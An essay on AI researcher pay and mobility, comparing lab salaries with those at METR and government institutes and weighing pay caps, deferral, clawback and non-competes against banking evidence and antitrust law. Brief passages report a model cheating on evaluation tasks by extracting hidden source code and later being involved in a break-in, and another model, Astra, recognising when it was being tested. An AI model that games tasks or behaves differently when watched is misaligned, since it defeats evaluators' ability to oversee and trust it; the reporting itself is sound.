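The labs' success has made many of their employees rich enough to fund outside safety research. But METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their staff to protect its independence, although it accepts free computing. Other nonprofits can take such gifts, but an evaluator that did would find it harder to convince people that its reports on the donors' employer were impartial.

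### What a fixed grant buys

Rising pay does more harm to groups whose income is fixed. METR's older advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The midpoint of the 2026 range is about 50% higher than the older midpoint of $261,500. The two jobs differ, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much pay has risen, but the numbers are realistic enough for an example.

Suppose a nonprofit has a grant of $10 million a year and spends $2 million of it on computing and offices. The other $8 million pays for 30 researchers at $261,500 each. If other employers raise their pay and the nonprofit has to spend $394,500 per researcher to compete, the same money pays for only 20. To keep all 30, it would need a grant of $13.8 million a year, even though the research itself hasn't changed.

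Whether safety research shrinks as well depends on where the ten people go. If they all join labs' safety teams, 30 people still do safety research, and ten of them probably have better equipment. If six of the ten end up in capability work instead, 24 safety researchers remain.

Donors could give the nonprofit the extra $3.8 million. But if every nonprofit gets a bigger grant while the number of qualified people stays the same, most of the new money goes to higher pay for people already doing the work. Parikh said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people, but it would take several years for higher pay to attract many more and for them to be trained.

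The shortage also limits what governments can ask of evaluators. METR said in its 2026 advertisement that it did not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would need. One bill under discussion in Washington would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits, which would increase demand for the same few people. Painter thought clear rules would persuade more lab employees to join METR. The rules might do so by giving the job more authority, but those employees would still have to give up their unvested shares.

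### What governments can pay

Government institutes can pay even less. The standard pay scale for US civil servants ends just under $200,000 a year, about $90,000 below the bottom of METR's range. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute. If that is a year's budget, it would cover the salaries of 50 people at the top of the civil service scale, with nothing left for computers. The same money would pay for 25 people at the midpoint of METR's range, or the average stock awards of fewer than seven OpenAI employees.

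Government institutes can offer benefits besides pay, such as influence over policy and access to unreleased models, but their staff can't always say what they think. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left Britain's AI Security Institute after a year as a communications officer so that she could speak freely, according to Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* A safety researcher who leaves a lab for a government job may give up most of her pay without gaining much freedom to criticise.

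### Should safety researchers work inside the labs?

People who have turned down lab jobs and people who have taken them often start from the same fact, that lab staff see much more than outsiders do. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* lists access to frontier models and computing power among the reasons to join. Some safety research depends heavily on this access, such as testing whether a new model could help with a particular kind of attack, or deliberately building a model with a dangerous trait to see whether safety methods can detect it. Outsiders often have to do such work on public models that are months behind. Supporters of joining also ask how a lab could build a safe system if nobody who knew how was willing to work there.

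In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) treat the labs' advantage as a reason not to join them. They work at Stanford and the University of Texas, where friends and colleagues have left academic posts. They note that the median researcher at OpenAI now gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour, using models months ahead of the public ones. As more people with AI expertise move into what Chandar and Frazier call the "Silicon Tower", fewer people outside it know enough to help govern it.

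People disagree partly about how much one more person inside a lab can change. Critics of joining argue that a lab mainly produces more powerful AI, whatever its safety team does, and that a good safety team mostly makes the lab more respectable. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a former employee's failed attempt to change the company from within. One such account doesn't prove much, because people who quietly improve a decision rarely write about it. A lab may also keep their success secret, since describing it would mean admitting what it had nearly done.

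Outsiders have had some success checking labs' claims, but only with the labs' permission. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model repeatedly cheated on hard tasks, sometimes by extracting hidden source code to get the answer. METR gave OpenAI its report before the launch. OpenAI released the model, which was then involved in the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI later asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help investigate.

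METR also spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that something was missing, while an employee who had seen the same evidence probably couldn't have published any of it.

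Neither kind of researcher can make a lab wait. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Astra's testers then found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

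Outside criticism may work partly through the competition for staff. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that companies respond to critics partly because they fear their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he wants more people to criticise the companies, both from inside and outside. If he is right about why companies respond, inside and outside critics need each other. Employees learn from outside reports what their company would rather not discuss, and those reports worry executives more when the readers include researchers who could leave.

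The same researcher might therefore contribute more in one place than the other, depending on how many people already work there. Suppose a lab with 200 safety researchers hires five of METR's 35 staff. The lab's safety team grows by 2.5%, while METR shrinks by 14%. ChinaTalk refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", and if few other organisations can do the same checks, those five people would be very hard to replace. The lab may still be the better place for research that needs daily access to an unreleased model. But once the five work for the lab, they can't check its claims on behalf of outsiders, however good they are, because outsiders have no particular reason to believe them.

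## Would limits on pay make AI development safer?

If frontier labs paid less, METR and government institutes would find it easier to hire. Lower pay might also weaken some of the incentives to take risks. Regulators have tried this with banks since the financial crisis, using several kinds of limit. Take a researcher who earns a salary of $1 million and a bonus of $4 million:

- **A cap on total pay.** If the cap is $3 million, she loses $2 million a year.
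- **A cap on bonuses relative to salary.** If her bonus can be at most twice her salary, her employer can pay her a salary of $1.67 million and a bonus of $3.33 million. She still earns $5 million.
- **Deferral and clawback.** Her employer pays part of the bonus years later, and takes it back if her work turns out to have caused harm.
- **Safety-linked pay.** She gets $1 million of the bonus only if, say, outside testers find that her model's safeguards work.

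There seems to be no well-known proposal to impose any of these on frontier labs, and the EU's AI Act has no rules on pay. The closest thing to a cap was OpenAI's limit on investors' and employees' returns, which it dropped in 2025. Microsoft said in 2024 that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity, which is related to AI safety but much narrower.

### How bidding for bankers can make banks fail

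*The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay* (Thanassoulis, 2012) makes the best-known economic case for limiting pay. When a bank bids for a rival's staff and loses, it still pushes up what the rival has to pay them. The rival has less money to absorb losses, so it is more likely to fail. The losing bidder ignores this harm because it falls on the rival. The argument holds even if no banker is reckless or badly supervised.

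For example, Bank A has $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debt, and Bank B has $80 billion of assets. The best team of bankers turns each dollar into $1.10 on average, and the second-best team turns it into $1.05. The best team is worth an extra 5% of $80 billion to Bank B, so Bank B bids up to $4 billion. Bank A has more assets for the team to invest, so it matches the bid and wins. It promises the team 3.6% of whatever its assets are worth at the end of the year, which is $4 billion on average.

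Thanassoulis gives a bank's chance of failure as

*G × [(w + D) / (αS(1 − q))]^γ*

where *S* is its assets, *D* its debts, *w* the bankers' fixed salary, *q* the share of final assets they get as a bonus and *α* their skill. *G* and *γ* describe how common large losses are. Raising either *w* or *q* makes failure more likely. Without any bonuses, Bank A could lose 8% of its assets before it was unable to cover its debts. With them, it can lose only 4.5%.

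Now a regulator limits bonuses to 4% of a bank's final assets. Bank B would need 4.5% of its smaller assets to offer $4 billion, so it can bid only $3.52 billion unless it adds a salary. Bank A wins by paying $3.52 billion, which is 3.2% of its own assets and below the limit. Mainly by restricting Bank B's bid, the limit has cut Bank A's pay bill by 12% and made it safer, since it can now survive a loss of 5.0%.

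A very strict limit does the opposite, because banks switch to salaries, which don't shrink in a bad year. If Bank A paid the team a fixed $4 billion, a loss of just over 4.0% would ruin it. In this model, taxing bonuses reduces what bankers take home, but banks fail as often as before.

In the 2011 working-paper version, Thanassoulis noted that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each spent an amount equal to half their shareholders' equity on pay in a single year just before the crisis. The paper's rough calculation suggested that pay could raise a financial institution's risk of default by a quarter.

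Pay puts less financial pressure on frontier labs than on banks. In the middle of 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to cover more than 17 years of staff costs, and most of those costs were in shares, which use up no cash and fall in value when the company does. A smaller lab that was short of money might release a model early to pay its staff, but at the largest labs, pressure to release early is much more likely to come from computing costs. Thanassoulis' argument is therefore a weak reason to limit pay at the leading AI companies, even if it is right about banks.

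### What labs would do with the savings

A cap on pay would also leave labs with more money for chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens to safety when an input to AI development gets cheaper. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win a race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely:

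*performance = B × (computing for performance)^β*

*safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)*

Safety here means the odds against disaster, so a safety level of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 10% chance of disaster. *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder a more capable system is to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues call the cost of keeping a system safe the "safety tax".

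If a developer multiplies both budgets by *c*, its safety level is multiplied by *c^(α − θβ)*. Extra computing power therefore makes it safer only if *α* is greater than *θβ*. When *θ* is 1, safety has to improve faster with computing power than performance does. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values and found that the same condition determines whether cheaper computing helps when identical developers compete.

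Suppose a pay cap saves a lab $2 billion. The lab already spends $8 billion on computing for performance and $2 billion on computing for safety, and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster changes as follows:

| Where the $2 billion goes | Performance harms safety a little (*θ* = 0.5) | Performance harms safety a lot (*θ* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Split as before | 9.6% | 10.4% |
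| All to performance | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| All to safety | 7.3% | 7.3% |

In this example, how the lab spends the money it saves on pay matters more than the size of *θ*. A racing lab would probably put most of it into performance, and the cap would then make a disaster more likely in both columns. In that case, high pay would have slowed the lab down, because money that goes to researchers can't be spent on chips.

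The model contains no researchers, so it only weakly supports conclusions about pay. Jensen and colleagues left them out partly because companies can get more chips fairly easily when the price falls, but not more researchers. A pay cap would therefore mostly leave labs with the same researchers and more money for chips. Nobody knows the right values of *α*, *β* and *θ* for frontier models, and there is much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

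The $2 billion saving is also a high estimate. Halving Anthropic's entire pay bill would save about $0.8 billion a quarter, or 8% of what it spends on computing. Most of the saving would be in shares, which Anthropic would have to sell to investors before it could buy chips. The effect on safety would probably be small in either direction.

A cap might do more for safety by changing where researchers work. A reckless lab can now offer worried researchers an extra $1 million to join. If every lab already paid the maximum, a reckless lab couldn't outbid a careful one, and the careful lab would have an advantage in hiring them. But labs would compete harder with benefits the cap didn't cover, such as access to chips. A lab that couldn't raise pay might promise its researchers a bigger training run, just as investment banks expanded their trading partly to keep staff.

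### The European bonus cap

The EU's cap on bankers' bonuses took effect in January 2014. It limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed, but did not limit total pay. It covered senior managers and other "material risk takers", such as traders whose decisions could endanger the bank.

Banks responded mainly by raising fixed pay. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, followed executives at 45 large EU banks from 2010 to 2016. They compared those whose contracts allowed bonuses above the new limit with those whose contracts already complied. The affected executives' bonuses fell by about €0.5 million a year on average, but their fixed pay rose, and their expected total pay didn't change significantly.

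Bankers had warned that the best people would leave. More of the affected executives did leave, but the increase came from chief executives of banks that were doing badly, and more experienced or better-paid executives were no more likely to leave. This is some evidence against the bankers' warning, though only 24 executives at nine banks were above the limit. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if regulators cut people's pay, since these executives lost almost nothing.

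Less senior bankers had a similar experience. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), of the Bank of England, studied risk-takers at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. When someone's bonus came close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew much faster than their colleagues' the following year, and their total pay did not clearly fall. Only about 4% of the risk-takers were that close.

There is no good evidence that the cap reduced risk. Colonnello and colleagues found that banks with more affected executives became no safer, and several measures suggested they became riskier, possibly because a higher fixed salary protects executives when a gamble fails. But banks were also adjusting to new capital rules and the European debt crisis, and in the published version, Colonnello and colleagues (2023) call their evidence "only suggestive". According to Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?*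 (2023), no study of real banks had clearly identified how the cap affected the risks individual bankers take.

Experiments have been somewhat more encouraging. City AM's *Bank of England paper says banker bonus cap can reduce excessive risk-taking* describes one in which university students made investment decisions. The researchers concluded that some well-designed limits on bonuses could reduce excessive risk-taking. But Colonnello and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment, a cap worked only when the bonus didn't depend on reaching a performance target, and most bankers' bonuses do.

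Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, while the EU kept its own. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares British and EU banks before and after the change. Over the next two years, top managers' total pay rose by 18.7% at British banks relative to EU ones. Their variable pay rose by 32.1%, while their fixed pay fell by 15.4%. Shareholders did not measurably gain, which De Angelis and colleagues attribute to fiercer bidding for staff.

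The rise in pay after the cap was abolished is the best evidence that a limit on bonuses can hold down pay by restraining rivals, as Thanassoulis argued. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that total pay didn't fall when the cap was introduced. Perhaps banks were unwilling to cut anyone's pay in 2014 but gave smaller raises afterwards. Powerful executives may also have used the abolition to pay themselves more, but this wouldn't explain the smaller rise among less senior staff.

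Abolishing the cap had mixed effects on risk. De Angelis and colleagues found little sign that extreme losses had become more likely, though two years is a short time to detect such a change. But British banks borrowed more, and their share prices became 15% to 22% more sensitive to swings in the whole market. Bigger bonuses should encourage this market risk, because bankers can offset their own exposure to it by trading with their own money.

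Banks are still undoing the arrangements they made to get around the cap. In 2028, HSBC will stop paying senior staff special fixed allowances worth up to 150% of base salary, and Barclays announced a similar change in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC moves to Wall Street bonus model, cuts fixed-pay deals*. A cap on total pay would be harder to avoid in this way. Israel has one for its finance industry, and Colonnello and colleagues cite a study that found it reduced executives' ability to extract excessive pay, though that finding is about fairness to shareholders rather than risk.

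### Paying people later

Deferring pay is aimed more directly at the problem that Acharya, Pagano and Volpin described, in which people leave before the risks they took come to light. For example, a researcher might be promised a $10 million bonus if her work has caused no serious accident by the payment date. The chance of an accident is 2% a year if she is careful and 10% if she is careless. She values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today.

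| Bonus due after | Chance of getting it if careful | Chance of getting it if careless | What being careful is worth to her today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 90% | $0.7 million |
| 5 years | 90% | 59% | $1.9 million |
| 20 years | 67% | 12% | $0.8 million |

A bonus paid after five years gives her a much stronger reason to be careful than one paid after one year, because careless work has more time to cause an accident. With a 20-year wait, being careful makes an even larger difference to her chances of getting the bonus, but the money is so distant that she cares less about it. Even the five-year delay lowers the value of the bonus to her from $8.9 million to $5.6 million if she is careful, so her employer may have to pay her another $3.3 million to stop her from leaving.

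In practice, employers would also change the rest of her contract. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, analysed how shareholders would respond to deferral rules if they wanted less care than society does. A moderate deferral rule reliably increases care only if the manager has good outside options. Rival offers then determine how much her whole package must be worth, so shareholders can get more care only by making her pay depend on a longer record. Shareholders who want a lot of care would defer her pay for a long time anyway, so the rule raises costs mainly for those who want less.

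If an employee has poor outside options, shareholders can get more care from her by offering a bigger bonus, and the effect of a rule deferring bonuses then depends on how quickly faults come to light. A very strict rule backfires in every case, because more care requires a bigger bonus, and bigger bonuses cost more to delay. Leading AI researchers have excellent outside options, so moderate deferral suits them better than it suits most employees.

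Hoffmann and colleagues are less hopeful about clawback. Shareholders who have to defer a bonus already want it to depend on the bank's survival, so a rule requiring this adds nothing. They can also replace some of the bonus with salary that nobody can take back. In the model, clawback helps only if the manager has good outside options and the rule also covers salary.

Studies of real banks give deferral modest support. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined Britain's 2010 pay code, which made banks defer part of their executives' bonuses. The risk that British banks posed to the wider financial system rose less than the risk posed by other British companies, but more chief executives left without being forced out. De Angelis and colleagues note that the improvement disappears when British banks are compared with EU or American banks.

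Deferral also seems to cost banks money. In 2016, British regulators raised the minimum delay from three years to five or seven for some senior bankers. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that the affected bankers' total pay then rose more than their colleagues', which suggests that banks were compensating them for the wait. Banks also reduced their voluntary deferral. In October 2025, Britain cut the wait for senior bankers' full bonuses from eight years to four, according to Banker.bg's *Шефовете на британски банки са получили 29 млн. паунда през 2025-а* (2026).

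### Shares, founders and foreign employers

Most pay at AI companies comes in shares, which makes a cap difficult to design. A cap of $3 million on new grants wouldn't have affected the Anthropic engineer whose $1 million of options grew to $66 million. A cap on the shares' eventual value would have limited that gain, but it would also have removed most of the reason to join a start-up. A limit on bonuses relative to salary would be easy to avoid if regulators counted shares as fixed pay, as British banks' share allowances show.

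Vesting already defers much of researchers' pay, usually over four years. But an engineer whose work causes harm normally keeps her shares as long as she stays. Labs could change this by adding a clawback to unvested shares, without deferring more pay than they do now.

How well the threat of losing unvested shares would deter a researcher depends on whether investigators could trace the harm to her before the shares vest. A researcher with $33 million in unvested shares might earn $1 million in extra pay by taking a shortcut. If the shortcut adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that is traced to her in time, her expected loss is $330,000, and she still gains by taking it. If it adds five points, her expected loss is $1.65 million, which is more than she gains. When 200 people have worked on a model, the chance of tracing a fault to one of them may be well below one in a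 hundred.

Clawback would do least to prevent the worst disasters, because an accident that destroyed the company would make a researcher's shares worthless whether or not her employer could take them back. The threat matters mainly for accidents the company survives. It could also backfire, since someone who stands to lose $33 million has a strong reason to hide a fault she finds in her own work.

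Pay limits would barely affect founders, who make many of the riskiest decisions. Anthropic's seven founders hold about $200 billion of its shares, or nearly $29 billion each. A release that raises the share price by 1% makes each of them about $290 million richer. No limit on salary or yearly bonuses comes close to offsetting that gain. Regulators could instead limit how soon founders may sell, but a founder who can't sell for ten years still gains from a higher price.

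Other countries could also outbid a country that capped pay. Leading researchers in China earn over $14 million a year, so an American cap of $5 million would make Chinese offers much more attractive to people willing to move. Thanassoulis found that strict bonus caps are a bad choice for a regulator that controls only a few of the banks competing for staff, but that modest caps can still help. The United States would be in a stronger position than Britain was, because most of the leading labs are American. But a cap high enough not to drive researchers away might have little effect.

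### Paying for safety

Tying pay to safety goals wouldn't require anyone to earn less. Based on Bénabou and Tirole's model, a bonus for safety could help if labs could measure safety work well. But people might try to improve the measure instead of safety itself. For example, if executives lost $1 million for every reported incident, reports would probably fall faster than actual incidents.

Hoffmann and colleagues mention a proposal to tie bank chief executives' pay to the price of insurance against their bank's default. Executives can't easily fake this price, which rises when investors think the bank has become riskier. No similar market prices the harm that an AI company might do to outsiders. Test results are a poor substitute, since models such as Astra can often tell that they are being tested. Labs could more safely reward steps that outsiders can check directly, such as giving evaluators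 the access they were promised or finishing agreed tests before a release, even if nobody could yet measure how safe the model was.

### Why labs can't simply agree on a cap

A lab can limit pay on its own, but it would then lose researchers to its rivals. An agreement among labs to adopt the same limit would almost certainly be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between employers to hold down pay much like an agreement between sellers to fix prices. Prosecutors don't have to show that the agreement did any harm. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. In 2025, a federal jury in Nevada convicted a home-care executive of conspiring to fix nurses' wages.

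Labs might argue that their agreement would protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

Such agreements deserve suspicion because employers profit from them whether or not they improve safety. If five labs each employed 400 researchers and held down each researcher's pay by $1 million a year, together they would save $2 billion a year. The researchers could sue for three times their losses, or $6 billion for each year of the agreement. Agreements not to recruit each other's staff raise similar legal problems.

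American basketball teams can legally cap salaries together because they negotiated the cap with the players' union, and antitrust law makes an exception for such bargains. AI researchers could in principle form a union and accept a cap in return for binding safety rules. Those rules would also stop the labs from simply keeping the savings. Without such a bargain, the labs would need Congress to impose a cap or exempt them from antitrust law.

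## Would limits on moving between companies make AI development safer?

A cap on pay makes rivals' offers smaller, while other limits stop researchers from accepting those offers or make them wait before they start. Most of these other limits are contract terms that employers choose for their own benefit, whether or not they improve safety, so many places restrict them by law.

### Non-competes and garden leave

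Non-competes can stop departing employees from founding a rival as well as joining one. On *garden leave*, an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll for a while but may not work for a rival. Suppose a researcher with a salary of $1 million resigns on January 1. Under an unpaid six-month non-compete, she loses $500,000 in salary before she can start at a rival. On six months' garden leave, she keeps her salary but still can't start at the rival until July.

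California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters, treats non-competes as void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this has also applied to agreements signed in other states. A void term can still deter people from changing jobs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes exit papers that made departing OpenAI staff liable for damages if they broke obligations including "non-competition". A California court would almost certainly have refused to enforce a ban on joining a rival, but the employee might not have known that. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that people with non-competes changed employers less, even in states that don't enforce them.

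The United States has no nationwide ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted one in 2024, but a federal court blocked it before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Sweeping Noncompete Ban May Be Gone*. The FTC now acts against individual employers. In April 2026 it ordered the pest-control company Rollins to stop enforcing non-competes against more than 18,000 workers. An earlier order released nearly 1,800 workers at a pet cremation business from non-competes but left out senior employees who hold equity, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Employer to End Blanket Noncompete Agreements*. A similar order against an AI company might leave out many of its leading researchers, since nearly all of them are paid partly in shares.

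English courts enforce non-competes that go no further than an employer needs to protect its legitimate interests. Google DeepMind, based in London, uses non-competes. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports a wait of six to twelve months for the company's British staff, and Fortune (2025) describes engineers on full salary with no active work.

The British government proposed in 2023 to limit non-competes to three months, but never legislated. The next government consulted from November 2025 to February 2026 on options including a time limit and an outright ban. The 2023 proposal would not have restricted garden leave, so DeepMind could have got much the same delay by giving its researchers longer notice periods and putting them on garden leave.

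### Agreements not to recruit

In a *no-poach agreement*, employers promise not to recruit each other's staff, who may never learn of the agreement. Between 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other companies had such agreements with one another. Steve Jobs of Apple told Sergey Brin of Google in 2005 that hiring from one of Apple's teams would mean war. The US Justice Department began investigating in 2009, and the companies dropped the agreements. About 64,000 employees later sued and won settlements of $435 million, or roughly $6,800 each before legal fees.

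Gibson (2021), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, estimated that the agreements lowered salaries by an average of 5.6%, or $11,200 a year for someone who would otherwise have earned $200,000. They also reduced stock bonuses. He compared salaries that workers at the colluding companies and elsewhere reported to the website Glassdoor, before and after the investigation. The investigation coincided with a deep recession, which may have affected the two groups of companies differently, although Gibson controlled for differences between employers and jobs. His average covers all kinds of staff, and the loss could be far larger for AI researchers, whose pay depends much more on rival bids.

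Plain no-poach agreements are illegal in the United States for much the same reason as a joint cap on pay, and the FTC is also pursuing milder versions. In February 2026 it finalised an order against Adamas, a building-services company whose contracts barred its clients from hiring its workers (The National Law Review, *FTC Continues Commitment to Enforcement Actions to Cease Alleged Unfair Labor-Market Practices*).

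A safety defence would probably fail, as it would for a pay cap. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in September 2026, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow down AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. He would presumably be even more suspicious of an agreement that reduced the companies'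 wage costs.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Trade-secret law lets people change jobs but forbids them to take or use their old employer's confidential information. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't keep someone out of a job merely because of what she knows. The law protects documents much better than tacit knowledge. An employer has a strong case against a researcher who copies a file containing a training recipe, but will probably never find out if she just remembers that an experiment failed and steers her new team away from it.

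Apple sued OpenAI under this law on July 10, 2026. In its complaint, Apple accuses two former employees who went to OpenAI of systematically stealing confidential data, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the dispute is about consumer devices, not AI models. But the case tests how far an employer can use the courts when a competitor hires many of its people. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple employees was legal in California, but that OpenAI had a problem if those employees took confidential documents and the company was using them.

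OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August it published messages in which Apple employees kept asking Chang Liu, one of the two men, for help finding files after he had left Apple, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

At a hearing on October 14, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for evidence, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports. Those 14 are about 3% of OpenAI's former Apple staff. The judge called Apple's request for a much wider search a "huge ask". The agreement doesn't settle whether OpenAI stole anything or require anyone to leave their job. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused someone who had returned to Apple of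 sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

Companies can also use trade-secret suits to discourage a rival from hiring. OpenAI accused Apple of doing this, and it called a similar suit by Musk's xAI harassment, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI asks court to dismiss trade-secret lawsuit from Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). xAI had alleged that OpenAI hired xAI staff to learn the secrets of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

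### Acquihires and national borders

Competition authorities can review an acquihire if they treat it as a merger. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, as a merger and cleared it. Even if an authority blocked such a deal, the researchers could resign and apply for the same jobs one by one. A review is therefore better at keeping a team together than at keeping any one researcher from joining a rival. Authorities also judge these deals by whether they harm competition, but in some models of racing, a deal that reduces competition might make AI safer.

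Governments can also restrict movement between countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A month later The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's purchase of their company. The United States has no general ban on researchers emigrating, but since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

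These travel limits can slow the spread of know-how between countries, but they do nothing to slow a race between two companies in the same city. They can also drive researchers away. A Chinese student in California who expects to lose her passport if she goes home has good reason to stay, and a researcher in Beijing who sees the rules tightening may leave early. The limits also make it harder for researchers from rival countries to meet and discuss safety, which matters if the 1,000 or more signatories of the July petition are right that slowing down requires international cooperation.

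### What happens when states enforce non-competes

In 1985 Michigan's legislators repealed the state's ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors' employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce non-competes. They found that Michigan inventors became 8.1% less likely to change employers. The drop was larger among inventors with very specialised skills, which most frontier AI researchers also have.

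*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that Michigan's move to enforcing non-competes drove some inventors to states that didn't enforce them, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to leave.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied every change in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, patenting fell by 16% to 19%. They checked whether only worthless patents had disappeared, and concluded that innovation itself had fallen.

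Economists usually count this slowdown as a drawback, but someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might welcome it. If AI research slowed by the same amount, a year's progress would take between 14 and 15 months. The true figure for AI could be very different, because the patents come from every industry and frontier labs keep their best ideas secret. Safety research would presumably slow too.

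Limits on moving may also strengthen existing companies. Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, combined job histories from LinkedIn with changes in state law. Stricter enforcement of non-competes led to fewer departures and fewer new companies in knowledge-intensive fields, but existing companies in those fields invested more in equipment. At a frontier lab, equipment is mostly chips, so non-competes could leave fewer labs in the race but lead each of them to buy more computing power.

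Non-competes also seem to filter out weaker founders. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2018), in *Screening Spinouts?*, found that where non-competes were enforced more strictly, fewer people left to start a company in the same industry, but the companies they did start were larger and more likely to survive. In AI, non-competes may therefore deter many small start-ups that would never have trained a frontier model, while only delaying the few that would.

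### Are riskier projects more dangerous?

Conti (2014), in *Do non-competition agreements lead firms to pursue risky R&D projects?*, studied American patents and changes in how strictly states enforced non-competes. He found that stricter enforcement led companies to produce more breakthroughs and more failures, with fewer inventions in between. They also worked more often in technical areas that were new to them.

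For example, a company might choose between a steady project that will certainly earn $10 million and a long shot that has a 10% chance of earning $150 million and otherwise earns nothing. The long shot is worth $15 million on average. But without non-competes, if it succeeds, rivals will hire the team, copy the invention and take 40% of the profit, which cuts its average value to $9 million. Rivals won't do this with the steady project, so the company picks the long shot only if non-competes are in place.

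In Conti's data, companies that could hold on to their employees took more risks, so a lab with less to fear from poaching may not become more cautious. In Acharya, Pagano and Volpin's model of bankers, limited mobility reduces risk-taking, because managers who stay long enough can't escape the results of a bad project. Both effects could occur in AI labs. Researchers who can't leave might hide fewer faults, while their employer uses the extra security to try bolder ideas.

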